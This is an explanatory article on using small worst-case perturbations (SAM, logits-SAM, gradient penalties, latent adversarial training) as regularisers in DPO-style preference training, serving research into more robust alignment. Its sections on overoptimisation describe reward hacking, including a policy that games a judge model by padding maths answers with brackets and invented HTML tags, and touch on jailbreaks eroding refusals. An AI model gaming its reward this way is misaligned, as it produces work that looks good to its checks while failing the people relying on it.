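# Small worst-case perturbations as regularisers in language-model preference training

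## Preference training and the idea of a worst-case perturbation

Preference training is a late stage in making a language model, after the model has learned to predict text and, usually, to imitate good answers to instructions. For each prompt, a person or another model compares two responses and picks the better one. The prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response form a preference pair, and training makes the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one. Developers use this stage to make assistants more helpful and to teach them to refuse harmful requests. Researchers call the model being trained the policy, a term from reinforcement learning. The term refers to the model's probability distribution over responses $y$ to a prompt $x$, written $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts.

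Several methods add a worst-case perturbation to this process. They look for the small change, for instance to the parameters or the data, that does the most damage, and train the policy to be less affected by it. These methods are regularisers, additions to training that stop a model from fitting its data too closely.

### From comparisons to a loss

Most preference training assumes a model of choice that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each response has a hidden score, its reward $r(x,y)$, and the probability that a rater prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$ depends only on the difference between the two scores:

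$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal rewards give a coin toss. A difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%.

The older pipeline, reinforcement learning from human feedback, first fits a reward model to the comparisons and then trains the policy to score well on it, subject to a penalty:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

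Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference policy, a frozen copy of the model from before preference training. The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over responses sampled from the policy. It is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as the policy assigns more probability to responses that the reference policy would rarely produce. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the divergence is penalised. The penalty keeps the policy close to text on which the reward model is accurate, and it preserves some variety in the answers.

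Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to skip the separate reward model. The penalised objective has an exact solution, $\pi(y \mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta} / Z(x)$, where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big) + \beta \log Z(x)$. The awkward term $Z(x)$ would require a sum over all possible responses, but it is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry difference. What remains is a loss that one can compute directly from the preference pairs. With $h(y) = \log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ for the log-ratio of a response, it reads

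$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[h(y_w) - h(y_l)]\big)\Big].$$

The pair's margin is the difference $h(y_w) - h(y_l)$, before it is multiplied by $\beta$. It measures how much further the policy has moved towards the chosen response than towards the rejected one. DPO is still widely used. OLMo 3, a fully open family of models, has a DPO stage, and Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues (2026) used pairs from that stage for their experiments in *GAW-PO*.

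A popular variant drops the reference policy. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, pointed out that a model generates text from its own likelihoods, with no reference policy in sight, so DPO optimises one quantity and generation relies on another. In their experiments only about half of the training pairs ended DPO with the chosen response ahead in average log-probability. SimPO therefore uses that average as the reward. With $|y|$ for the number of tokens (word pieces) in a response, the margin and the loss are

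$$M = \frac{1}{|y_w|}\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \frac{1}{|y_l|}\log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(\beta M - \gamma)\big].$$

Every extra token lowers a summed log-probability, so without dividing by length, training would push the policy to inflate the probabilities of long responses. The scaled margin must exceed the target margin $\gamma$ before the loss treats the pair as more likely right than wrong. SimPO has no KL penalty, and nothing else in its loss forces the policy to stay close to its starting point. Meng and Chen's team found that it stayed close anyway, which they attributed to a small learning rate, varied data and the robustness of the models.

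### The pair weight

Both losses have the form $-\log \sigma(z)$, and the slope of that function is $-\sigma(-z)$. With $z = \beta M - \gamma$, the chain rule gives the gradient for one pair:

$$\nabla_\theta \ell = -\,\underbrace{\beta\, \sigma(\gamma - \beta M)}_{\text{pair weight}}\; \nabla_\theta M.$$

For DPO, set $\gamma = 0$ and use DPO's margin. The gradient of the margin gives the direction in which a pair pulls the parameters, and the pair weight says how hard it pulls. For SimPO with $\beta = 2$ and $\gamma = 1$, which lie in the range that Meng and colleagues recommend, the weight behaves like this:

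| Margin | Pair weight |
|---|---|
| −1 | 1.91 |
| 0 | 1.46 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.01 |

A well-separated pair saturates, meaning it has almost no further influence, and training concentrates on the pairs that the policy still ranks wrongly or barely gets right. This weighting is mostly helpful, since Rafailov and colleagues report in the DPO paper that a naive version without it can make the model degenerate.

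The weight never reaches zero, so every pair keeps pushing its margin up throughout training. The weight also depends only on the margin. Suppose the policy correctly scores one response higher by 1, but the labels are swapped. The margin becomes −1 and the pair's weight is 1.91 instead of 0.54, so it pushes the policy about three and a half times as hard, in the wrong direction. A difficult but correctly labelled pair with the same margin would get the same weight.

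### What goes wrong

Overoptimisation means raising a learned reward further while the quality that people want falls. The classic measurement comes from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human labels are expensive, they used a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers. They trained smaller proxy reward models on comparisons labelled by the gold model, then optimised a policy against the proxies. The gold reward rose at first and later fell. It followed $d(a - b\,d)$ when the policy picked the best of $n$ samples and $d(a - b \log d)$ under reinforcement learning, where $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the distance from the starting policy. The first curve peaks at $d = a/2b$, and further optimisation lowers the gold reward.

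In their experiments, a KL penalty made the run stop earlier along this curve without raising it, though they warned that the result might depend heavily on training settings. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) associates smaller KL penalties with more reward hacking, another name for the same problem. The two findings are compatible, because a weak penalty lets the policy move further past the peak, while a strong one limits the damage without raising the peak.

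DPO is also prone to over-optimisation, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods at seven values of $\beta$, with GPT-4 as the judge. Win rates rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. Under loose KL budgets, the models performed best after training on a quarter of the data, then declined before completing a single pass. Those models are old and small, but Dutulescu and colleagues also saw standard DPO degrade sharply as $\beta$ fell on a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model.

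Why this happens without a reward model remains contested. The DPO loss constrains only the difference between two log-ratios, so it can fall while both responses become less likely and probability shifts to text outside the comparisons. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes the problem to this missing constraint on total probability, whereas earlier accounts attributed it to pairs with near-identical responses or to the shape of the reward. In the 2024 summarisation experiments, performance first improved as the likelihood of chosen responses fell and got worse only beyond a threshold, so a falling likelihood is not bad in itself.

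More data helps, slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, modelled rewards as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$. They proved that a policy with KL budget $K$ and $M$ comparisons (here a count, not a margin) cannot gain more than

$$s\sqrt{2 \min\{K,\; \log(1 + 2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The data term comes from a simple observation. The comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, the policy knows nothing about the others, and the best of $k$ normal draws lies only about $s\sqrt{2\log k}$ above the mean. In the regime where data is the limit, doubling the gain means raising $pM$ to roughly the fourth power: from a thousand to a trillion. The bound holds however one uses the comparisons, so within this model no clever loss can beat it.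 A regulariser can at most bring the policy closer to it.

Their experiments used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. When labels were noiseless, the square root of $\log M$ explained 97 to 99% of the variation in peak reward, although plain $\log M$ fitted the smallest proxy almost as well. They selected and reweighted samples but did not train a policy.

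Wrong labels are the second recurring failure. Some are wrong only by chance, because raters in the Bradley-Terry model sometimes pick the lower-scoring response. When Aouad and colleagues sampled labels from that model using their gold rewards, 33.6% were the opposite of the noiseless labels. Others reflect carelessness, bias or real disagreement. Experimenters usually simulate all these errors by randomly swapping the chosen and rejected responses. *PLC-DPO* (2026), for example, swaps up to 30% of pairs and gives every method the same corrupted data.

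Moderate noise does fairly little harm. In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024), adding ten percentage points of wrong labels lowered performance by less than ten points while the noise rate stayed below 30%, but by 20 to 30 points once it passed 40%. Training still beat no training at 45% noise. Random swaps are convenient for testing but don't faithfully reproduce real raters' errors. *RE-PO* (2025) trained on a dataset with 227 human annotators and estimated how reliable each of them was. On Llama-3-8B, this raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 (how often a judge model prefers the answers to a fixed rival's, corrected for length) from 36.7 with plain DPO to 41.1. The gain suggests that unreliable labels do real harm in ordinary data, though it doesn't show how many labels were wrong.

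The third failure is that trained behaviour disappears. A model that refuses dangerous requests in ordinary wording may comply when the prompt is strange or deliberately crafted, or after someone fine-tunes it on unrelated data. The losses above give some reason to expect this, because they score the policy only on the prompts and responses in the dataset, at its current parameters. They do not directly constrain its behaviour on very different prompts, or at the slightly different parameters that later fine-tuning would produce.

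Preference training can itself erase older skills, a related problem that is easier to measure. Meng and colleagues report that Llama-3-8B-Instruct's score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, fell from 68.7% before preference training to 49.8% with DPO and 50.7% with SimPO. The Mistral counterpart's score barely fell with DPO. In a later round with better labels, the Llama model scored 55.7% with SimPO, and adding a term that trains the model to imitate good answers raised this to 64.1%.

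### The worst change within a radius

Ordinary training looks for parameters at which the loss $L$ is low. Worst-case training asks for parameters at which the loss stays low after the most harmful small change $\epsilon$:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{\|\epsilon\| \le \rho} \; L(\theta + \epsilon).$$

The radius $\rho$ limits the length of the change. The inner maximisation finds the worst change within that limit, and the outer minimisation trains the model to reduce the resulting loss. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so practical methods approximate it, often with a single step.

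To find that step, suppose the opponent wants to lower a margin $M$, and write $g$ for the margin's gradient at the current parameters. For a small change, $M(\theta + \epsilon) \approx M(\theta) + g \cdot \epsilon$. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality says that $g \cdot \epsilon$ cannot fall below $-\|g\|\,\|\epsilon\|$, and therefore not below $-\rho\|g\|$. Exactly one change within the radius reaches this floor (provided the gradient is not zero), namely the one that uses the full radius and points straight against the gradient:

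$$\epsilon^* = -\rho\, \frac{g}{\|g\|}.$$

An opponent who wants to raise a loss takes the same step with a plus sign.

Suppose a model has two parameters, its margin has gradient $(3, 4)$, and the perturbation radius is 0.05. The gradient has length 5, so the normalised gradient is $(0.6, 0.8)$ and the worst step is $(-0.03, -0.04)$. This step lowers the margin by about $3 \times 0.03 + 4 \times 0.04 = 0.25$, which is the radius times the gradient's length. A step of the same length, $(-0.04, 0.03)$, would leave the margin unchanged to first order.

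The gap between a random step and the worst step grows with the number of parameters. In $n$ dimensions, a random step typically moves the margin by only about $1/\sqrt{n}$ as much as the worst step of the same size. For a model with eight billion parameters, that is about 1/90,000, so random noise would be a very weak test. A limit on KL does not rule out the worst step either, as Gao and colleagues noted that tiny, well-aimed perturbations could change a policy's behaviour substantially while increasing KL only slightly.

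The "about" in the example hides the curvature of the margin. Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Learning Where It Matters*, apply this step to the average margin of a batch of pairs and give the next term of the expansion. The fall equals

$$\rho\|g\| - \frac{\rho^2}{2}\, v^\top H v + O(\rho^3),$$

where $v$ is the normalised gradient and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives. If the curvature $v^\top H v$ in the example were 10, the margin would fall by 0.2375 instead of 0.25. At ten times the radius the first-order estimate would be 2.5 and the correction 1.25, and the step might no longer be anywhere near the worst one. So a larger radius sets a harder test but makes the one-step opponent less trustworthy.

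It isn't obvious that training against small perturbations should help with the failures above, because neither a swapped label nor a strange prompt is a small change to the parameters. The hope is that margins based on noise, or on a shortcut such as response length, shrink quickly under small perturbations, while well-founded margins don't. This hypothesis about language models doesn't follow from the min-max formula, and only experiments can settle it.

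### Where the opponent can act

The worst-case perturbation in the example changed the parameters, so it affected every prompt at once. Training can also perturb the hidden states, the vectors that a model computes in its layers as it processes or generates text. Each prompt can then receive its own perturbation, which may stand in for an unusual input that nobody thought to write.

The perturbation can also be applied to a third place, the reward model. Finite comparisons leave many reward functions plausible, and the opponent picks one that fits the data reasonably well but gives the policy a low reward. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024) use this approach in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*. In their method, RPO, a penalty for fitting the comparisons badly limits the opponent's choice, as a radius would, and the adversarial reward model becomes an imitation loss in the training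 objective.

Finally, the opponent can change the data by shifting weight between preference pairs, with a limit on how much the reweighted dataset can differ from the original. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) studies DPO with this kind of perturbation. The opponent may give mislabelled pairs more weight, because it emphasises the pairs with the highest loss and mislabelled pairs tend to have high loss.

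## Sharpness-aware training: lowering the loss around the current parameters

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) estimates the worst small change to a model's parameters and takes the training gradient at the perturbed parameters. Foret, Kleiner and colleagues developed it for image classifiers in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (2020). A large network can fit its training data in many ways, and some of these solutions work much better on new data than others. Earlier research had linked the better solutions to flat regions of the loss, where a small move in any direction changes the loss little, whereas the loss rises steeply around a sharp minimum.

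### The two-step algorithm

For each batch of data, SAM does the following:

1. Compute the gradient $g = \nabla L(\theta)$ and step uphill to $\tilde\theta = \theta + \rho\, g/\|g\|$.
2. Compute the gradient at $\tilde\theta$, return to $\theta$, and descend with it: $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla L(\tilde\theta)$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate.

This takes two gradient computations instead of one, which nearly doubles the cost of an update.

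The uphill step is the worst-case step derived earlier, applied to a loss instead of a margin. To first order, it raises the loss by the radius times the gradient's length:

$$\max_{\|\epsilon\|\le\rho} L(\theta+\epsilon) \;\approx\; L(\theta) + \rho\,\|\nabla L(\theta)\|.$$

Training against the worst nearby parameters is roughly the same as ordinary training with a penalty on the length of the gradient. The gradient of that penalty is $\rho H g/\|g\|$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. $H$ is too large to write down for a model with billions of parameters, but step 2 gets the whole correction from one extra gradient, because $\nabla L(\theta + \rho g/\|g\|) \approx g + \rho H g/\|g\|$. The uphill step also depends on $\theta$, so exact differentiation would add another term. That term is of order $\rho^2$ unless the gradient is close to zero, and Foret and colleagues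 drop it. In an initial experiment, keeping it surprisingly made the results worse.

At a minimum the gradient is zero, so the penalty formula gives the same value whether the minimum is sharp or flat, but the updates just beside it differ. For the loss $\tfrac12 a\theta^2$ with $\theta$ slightly above zero, the uphill step moves $\theta$ by $\rho$, to a point where the slope is about $a\rho$. The update then shifts $\theta$ by about $\eta a \rho$, however close to the minimum it was. With $\rho = 0.05$ and $\eta = 0.01$, that shift is 0.0005 for a curvature of 1 and 0.05 for a curvature of 100. Training can therefore settle near the flat minimum but keeps bouncing around the sharp one, and in a network with many other directions to move in, the bouncing tends to carry the parameters elsewhere.

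The theoretical support is a bound on the loss that the model will have on new data. With high probability,

$$L_{\text{new}}(\theta) \le \max_{\|\epsilon\|\le\rho} L_{\text{train}}(\theta+\epsilon) + h\big(\|\theta\|^2/\rho^2\big),$$

where $h$ is an increasing function. The exact form of $h$ depends heavily on the proof, so Foret and colleagues replaced it with an ordinary penalty on the size of the weights. Their experiments carry more weight than the bound. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two sets of small labelled images, SAM lowered the test error of a well-tuned network from 2.2% to 1.6% and from 16.1% to 12.8%. They averaged five runs and allowed ordinary training twice as many passes through the data. They also reported that SAM resists wrong labels about as well as methods designed for that purpose, which makes it interesting for preference data.

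### What changes when the loss is DPO's

The gradient of the DPO loss on a batch is minus the average of $w_i \nabla M_i$, where $M_i$ is the margin of pair $i$ and $w_i$ is its pair weight. SAM steps along that gradient, so its perturbation is

$$\epsilon_{\text{SAM}} = -\rho\,\frac{\sum_i w_i \nabla M_i}{\big\|\sum_i w_i \nabla M_i\big\|}.$$

SAM's weights greatly reduce the influence of pairs that the policy has already learned. At the SimPO settings used earlier ($\beta = 2$, $\gamma = 1$), a pair with margin −1 has a weight of 1.91 and a pair with margin 2 has a weight of 0.09. If their margin gradients are equally long, the first pair counts about twenty times as much in SAM's direction. SAM's perturbation therefore mostly targets pairs that the policy gets wrong or barely right, including mislabelled ones.

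SAM also trains harder on a pair whose margin is fragile. Suppose the learned pair's margin falls from 2 to 1.5 in the perturbed model. SAM computes the pair's weight in that model, so the weight rises from 0.09 to 0.24.

SAM's response to wrong labels is less dangerous than it might seem. If a mislabelled pair's margin falls from −1 to −1.5, its weight rises only from 1.91 to 1.96, because no weight can exceed $\beta$. If all margins fell equally, pairs that the policy already ranks correctly would therefore gain relative influence, which may partly explain why SAM tolerates noise. In practice the falls aren't equal, because SAM's perturbation targets the high-weight pairs.

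### The squeezing effect

DPO can widen the margin between the chosen and rejected responses while the chosen response becomes less likely. Ren and Sutherland named this the squeezing effect in 2024, and other researchers call it likelihood displacement. It happens because a language model turns logits, its raw scores for each possible token, into probabilities that sum to one. A gradient step that lowers one token's log-probability raises each other token's logit in proportion to its own current probability.

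Suppose a model gives 80% probability to its most likely token, 15% to the chosen token and 5% to the rejected one. A gradient step of size 1 to lower the rejected token's log-probability changes the three logits by +0.80, +0.15 and −0.95. The new probabilities are about 90%, 9% and 1%. The most likely token gains about ten percentage points, and about six of them come from the chosen token, even though the step was meant to lower only the rejected one. DPO also pushes the chosen response up, but this may not be enough to compensate.

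Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization*, analyse whether SAM helps. They study a classifier with fixed features $\phi$ in which only the output layer learns, the same simplification that Ren and Sutherland used. Write $r$ for the residual, the vector of predicted probabilities minus the label (1 for the labelled class, 0 elsewhere). Split $r$ into components $e_k$ along the directions in which the loss curves with strength $\lambda_k$. Up to terms of order $\eta^2$, one SAM update gives

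$$e_k \leftarrow \Big(1 - \eta\mu\big[\lambda_k + \tilde\rho\,\lambda_k^2\big]\Big)\,e_k, \qquad \mu = \|\phi\|^2, \quad \tilde\rho = \rho\sqrt{\mu}/\|r\|.$$

With $\rho = 0$, this is ordinary gradient descent. For a chosen response, $\eta$ is positive and the residual shrinks fastest where the curvature is high. The analysis represents the push away from a rejected response as a negative $\eta$. The factor then exceeds 1, and the residual grows fastest in the high-curvature directions. Luo and colleagues identify this growth as the source of the squeezing.

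To slow that growth, $\rho$ must also be negative, but only because of the sign convention used here. Real DPO code keeps a positive learning rate and flips the sign of the rejected term, so an ordinary positive radius has the same effect. The perturbation makes the rejected response more likely, and the push away from it is weaker at that point. If $\eta\mu$ has size 0.1 and $\tilde\rho$ has size 0.5, growth per step falls from 5% to 3.75% in a direction with curvature 0.5, but only from 0.5% to 0.49% where the curvature is 0.05.

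The proof covers a single small step on one example. In that setting, SAM always limits the growth of the most confident wrong class, but showing that it also slows the fall of the pushed-down class requires extra technical conditions. A real model's features also change during training. To test the prediction, Luo and colleagues tracked probabilities while training GPT-2 on comparisons of answers to questions and Pythia-2.8B on comparisons of Reddit summaries. In both cases SAM made chosen responses more probable, slowed the fall in probability of rejected ones and stopped the model's most confident responses from becoming more probable.

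Full SAM was impractical for the larger runs. On two A100 GPUs, it ran out of memory with Pythia-2.8B even at a batch size of 1. Logits-SAM therefore perturbs only the output layer, which holds 4.6% of the trainable parameters in Pythia-2.8B and 1.8% in Mistral-7B. It adds 2 to 3% to the training time.

| Model and measure | DPO | DPO with logits-SAM |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B, dialogue: wins against the human-preferred response | 56.4% | 60.5% |
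| Pythia-2.8B, summaries: wins against the human-preferred response | 34.8% | 36.6% |
| Mistral-7B, AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled win rate | 13.1% | 13.9% |
| Mistral-7B, Arena-Hard (another test on open-ended instructions), win rate | 19.0% | 23.1% |
| Gemma-2B-IT, refusal of harmful test prompts | 70.8% | 75.4% |

DPO trains no separate reward model, and GPT models that played no part in training judged the first four comparisons. So quality was measured independently of the training loss, though not by people. Logits-SAM also improved results on all four of these comparisons when used with two other preference losses, SLiC-HF and CPO.

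The gains depend on the radius, which Luo and colleagues tuned while leaving the baseline at its recommended settings. Only one of the four radii they tried on Pythia, $10^{-4}$, beat plain DPO on all dialogue and summary measures. At $10^{-3}$, the win rate against human-preferred summaries dropped to 29.9%, well below DPO's.

The refusal result would matter most for safety, since DPO alone lowered Gemma's refusal rate from 72.3% to 70.8%, while DPO with logits-SAM raised it to 75.4%. But all the reported test rates are multiples of 1/65, so the test set probably had only 65 prompts, and the improvement over DPO alone would be three additional refusals. Adding logits-SAM to CHES, a filter that removes pairs likely to cause displacement, raised the rate from 78.5% to 87.7%, which would be six more refusals.

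### Flatness as a defence against reward hacking

The case for flatness is different when a separate reward exists. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that a policy often hacks a reward by finding a narrow peak, such as an odd format that happens to impress the judge. They penalise the squared length of the gradient with respect to the parameters (penalties on the gradient with respect to inputs belong to perturbations of the data). With $L$ as minus the expected reward and $\tau$ as the penalty's strength, they minimise $L + \tfrac{\tau}{2}\|\nabla L\|^2$. The penalty's gradient is $\tau H g$, which they estimate from two ordinary gradients:

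$$\tau H g \approx \frac{\tau}{\delta}\big[\nabla L(\theta + \delta g) - \nabla L(\theta)\big].$$

Adding the main gradient gives $(1 - \tau/\delta)\,\nabla L(\theta) + (\tau/\delta)\,\nabla L(\theta + \delta g)$. If $\tau = \delta$, only the gradient at the perturbed parameters remains. This is SAM's update, except that the uphill step has length $\delta\|g\|$ instead of a fixed $\rho$. The mathematics experiments set both constants to 0.001, so they tested a form of SAM, apart from some clipping of large gradients.

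The theory connects flatness to the accuracy of the reward. Suppose the true reward changes slowly between similar responses, by at most $\ell$ per unit of distance. A learned reward that jumps by more than $K$ between two responses within distance $d$ must then be wrong about that pair, provided $K > \ell d$. If such pairs make up a share $P$ of those that the policy produces, the reward model's Bradley-Terry loss exceeds the true reward's by at least

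$$2\,\big(\sigma(K) - \sigma(\ell d)\big)^2\, P.$$

For $K = 3$, $\ell d = 1$ and $P = 0.1$, this comes to about 0.01. A flat optimum in parameter space makes these jumps rarer under certain assumptions. Two of them, that the space of responses is continuous and that the policy adds Gaussian noise to an average response, don't hold for text. It's also unclear how to define the distance between two answers, and in a maths problem changing one digit can make a correct answer wrong.

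A jump in reward between near-identical responses reveals an error, but the absence of jumps doesn't show that the reward is right. If a reward model simply favours long answers, for example, changing a few words barely affects the reward, so the policy can converge to a broad, flat optimum that is wrong. Ackermann and colleagues warn that the penalty could even cause reward hacking in such cases, although they did not see it happen.

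In their main experiments, they trained Qwen 2.5 models with reinforcement learning. On AlpacaFarm, a dataset of instructions, a learned reward model scored the responses. On GSM8K, a dataset of maths problems, either a rule that checks the answer or a small language model judge scored them, and both of these GSM8K setups gave extra points for correct formatting.

| Task, reward and model size | No regularisation | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
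|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm, reward model, 1.5B | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| AlpacaFarm, reward model, 3B | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| GSM8K, rule, 1.5B | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| GSM8K, judge, 0.5B | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| GSM8K, judge, 1.5B | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

The AlpacaFarm figures are win rates against reference answers, and the GSM8K figures are accuracies on test problems with known solutions. Both measure quality separately from the reward used in training. However, GPT-4.1 Nano both labelled the reward model's training data and judged the final AlpacaFarm answers, so "true quality" there means one small model's preferences. GSM8K avoids this problem and gives the most striking result: the 1.5B model solved 37.5% of the problems before training and 1.9% after unregularised training against the judge. In the smaller model's runs, the judge's scores rose sharply while accuracy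 peaked early and then fell, as the policy filled its answers with brackets and invented HTML tags.

I don't think every row of the table is a fair comparison with the KL penalty, and the AlpacaFarm evidence is stronger on this point.

On GSM8K, Ackermann and colleagues took the KL strength from other experiments without tuning it, and they ran the gradient penalty at a higher learning rate. On AlpacaFarm they tuned both methods. They also repeated the whole 1.5B pipeline three times, and the gradient penalty beat the KL penalty each time, by 1.6 to 3.2 points.

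A third method, reference resets, did best in the repetition with the most accurate reward model. It keeps the KL penalty but periodically replaces the reference policy with the current policy. Ackermann and colleagues think resets work by indirectly flattening the optimum. In a summarisation experiment with Pythia-1B, with a larger reward model as the gold standard, resets raised the win rate from 62.2% to 78.1%. Once the reward had levelled off during that run, the gradient norm, the sharpness and the reward model's loss fell together. This supports the theory, but the sharpness estimate took the worst of 32 random perturbations, and random perturbations are a weak test in a billion dimensions. Resets did little for DPO, possibly because DPO has no reward model with sharp peaks to exploit.

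The penalty adds little to the total training time in this setting. In one maths experiment it raised the time for a policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, but generating the answers took 7.4 seconds. It is less clear which parameters are best to perturb. Ackermann and colleagues leave the output layer unperturbed, and their best win rate with Pythia-1B was 58.4%, against 53.6% when they perturbed all the parameters. Logits-SAM perturbs only the output layer. The tasks differ, and the Pythia comparison used one random seed, so the two results don't contradict each other, but neither supports a general rule.

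### From flat parameters to robust actions

One step of that theory comes from Lee and Yoon (2025), who studied continuous control, where an action is a list of numbers, such as the forces a robot applies at its joints. They combined SAM with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, to train policies that still earn reward when something disturbs their actions.

A change of variables links parameter perturbations to action perturbations. Let $\mu_\theta(s)$ be the policy's average action in situation $s$, and $J$ the matrix of its derivatives with respect to the parameters. A small parameter change $\epsilon$ shifts the average action by about $J\epsilon$. If the noise around the average stays the same, this has about the same effect on the reward as adding $J\epsilon$ to every action. So if a policy's reward stays high under all parameter changes within a given radius, it also stays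 high under the action changes that those parameter changes can produce.

How much protection this gives depends on $J$. Suppose one parameter moves the first component of the action by 2 per unit and another moves the second component by 0.1 per unit. Flatness within a radius of 0.05 then covers disturbances of up to 0.1 in the first component but only 0.005 in the second. The result as Ackermann and colleagues restate it gives an upper limit on the protected radius, which corresponds to the 0.1. A guarantee against disturbances in every direction would have to use the 0.005. The result also covers only disturbed actions under a given reward, not whether that reward is the right one, so the argument about reward hacking needs its further assumptions.

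### The rescaling objection

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues raised the main objection to this in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize for Deep Nets* (2017). One can often rescale a network's parameters to change its sharpness without changing its outputs. Networks that give the same output for every input perform equally well on new data, so sharpness alone cannot explain how well a network generalises.

Weights that define the same function can differ in sharpness, as a network with two weights shows. Let the output be $abx$ and the loss on a single example be $\tfrac12(ab-1)^2$. The weights $(1, 1)$ and $(10, 0.1)$ define the same function and fit the example perfectly. The largest curvature at these solutions is $a^2 + b^2$, which is 2 for the first and about 100 for the second. Within a radius of 0.05, the worst perturbation raises the loss to 0.0026 in the first case and 0.125 in the second. The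 same rescaling is possible in language models. An attention layer applies its value and output matrices in sequence, so multiplying one by ten and dividing the other by ten leaves the output unchanged.

Logits-SAM has this weakness too, because its effective radius $\tilde\rho$ contains the feature length $\sqrt{\mu}$. Doubling the features and halving the output weights leaves every logit unchanged but doubles the effect of a given $\rho$.

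Scale-invariant variants answer the objection by measuring each change relative to the size of the parameter. Adaptive SAM, which Kwon and colleagues proposed in 2021, is the best-known example. In the two-weight network, relative changes $u$ and $v$ turn the product into $ab(1+u)(1+v)$. Since $ab = 1$ at both solutions, the worst case is now the same for both. With $T$ as the diagonal matrix of the parameters' absolute values, the uphill step becomes

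$$\epsilon = \rho\,\frac{T^2 g}{\|Tg\|}.$$

This removes the dependence on this kind of rescaling, but it doesn't show that the resulting measure predicts anything.

The original bound also partly answers the objection, because it includes the size of the weights. In the two-weight example, the squared size is also $a^2 + b^2$, so an ordinary weight penalty already favours the flatter version. Preference training starts from an existing model and moves it a short way. SAM compares nearby points on one path, and ordinary training does not multiply one matrix by ten and divide the next by ten. The objection therefore applies much more strongly to comparing the sharpness of unrelated networks than to using SAM as a training method. It does mean that a radius has no universal meaning. A radius of 0.05 is a good default for Foret and colleagues' image networks, while logits-SAM needs about $10^{-4}$.

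Empirical studies disagree about whether sharpness predicts generalisation. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019), compared dozens of measures on thousands of image classifiers and found some based on sharpness among the best predictors. In 2023, Andriushchenko and colleagues tested newer models, including fine-tuned transformers. They found that sharpness, even in scale-invariant form, often did not correlate with generalisation, and that sharper models sometimes generalised better.

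There is little direct evidence from preference training. Cho and colleagues measured the largest curvature in the output layer at 158.8 after SimPO and 149.6 after DPO, although SimPO had the higher length-controlled win rate on all four of their models. The two methods minimise different losses, so their curvatures aren't really comparable. Luo and colleagues made a cleaner comparison, using the same DPO loss and the same starting model. Logits-SAM lowered the total curvature of Mistral-7B by 11% and also lowered the loss on held-out pairs. This fits the flatness account, but the improvement could instead have come from slowing the squeezing effect.

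## Latent adversarial training: perturbing hidden states during alignment

Latent adversarial training looks for a small harmful change to the hidden states, separately for each prompt, and trains the model to behave well despite it. Sharpness-aware training instead looks for one harmful change to the parameters and applies it to a whole batch.

Most of this work concerns safety. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to make a model comply with a harmful request it would normally refuse, and developers can't list every jailbreak in advance. Any jailbreak, however worded, can only work by changing the model's hidden states. If the model still refuses after the most harmful small change to those states, it may also refuse when an unfamiliar prompt produces a similar change.

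### The two loops

Split the model at some layer. The lower part $f_\theta$ turns a prompt $x$ into hidden states, and the upper part $g_\theta$ turns the hidden states into a distribution over responses. With $y$ as the desired response and $\delta$ as the change to the hidden states, the objective is

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\rho} L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta),\,y\big)\Big].$$

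The inner loop holds the parameters $\theta$ fixed and searches for $\delta$. The outer loop then holds $\delta$ fixed and takes an ordinary training step on $\theta$. The search starts again with the next batch.

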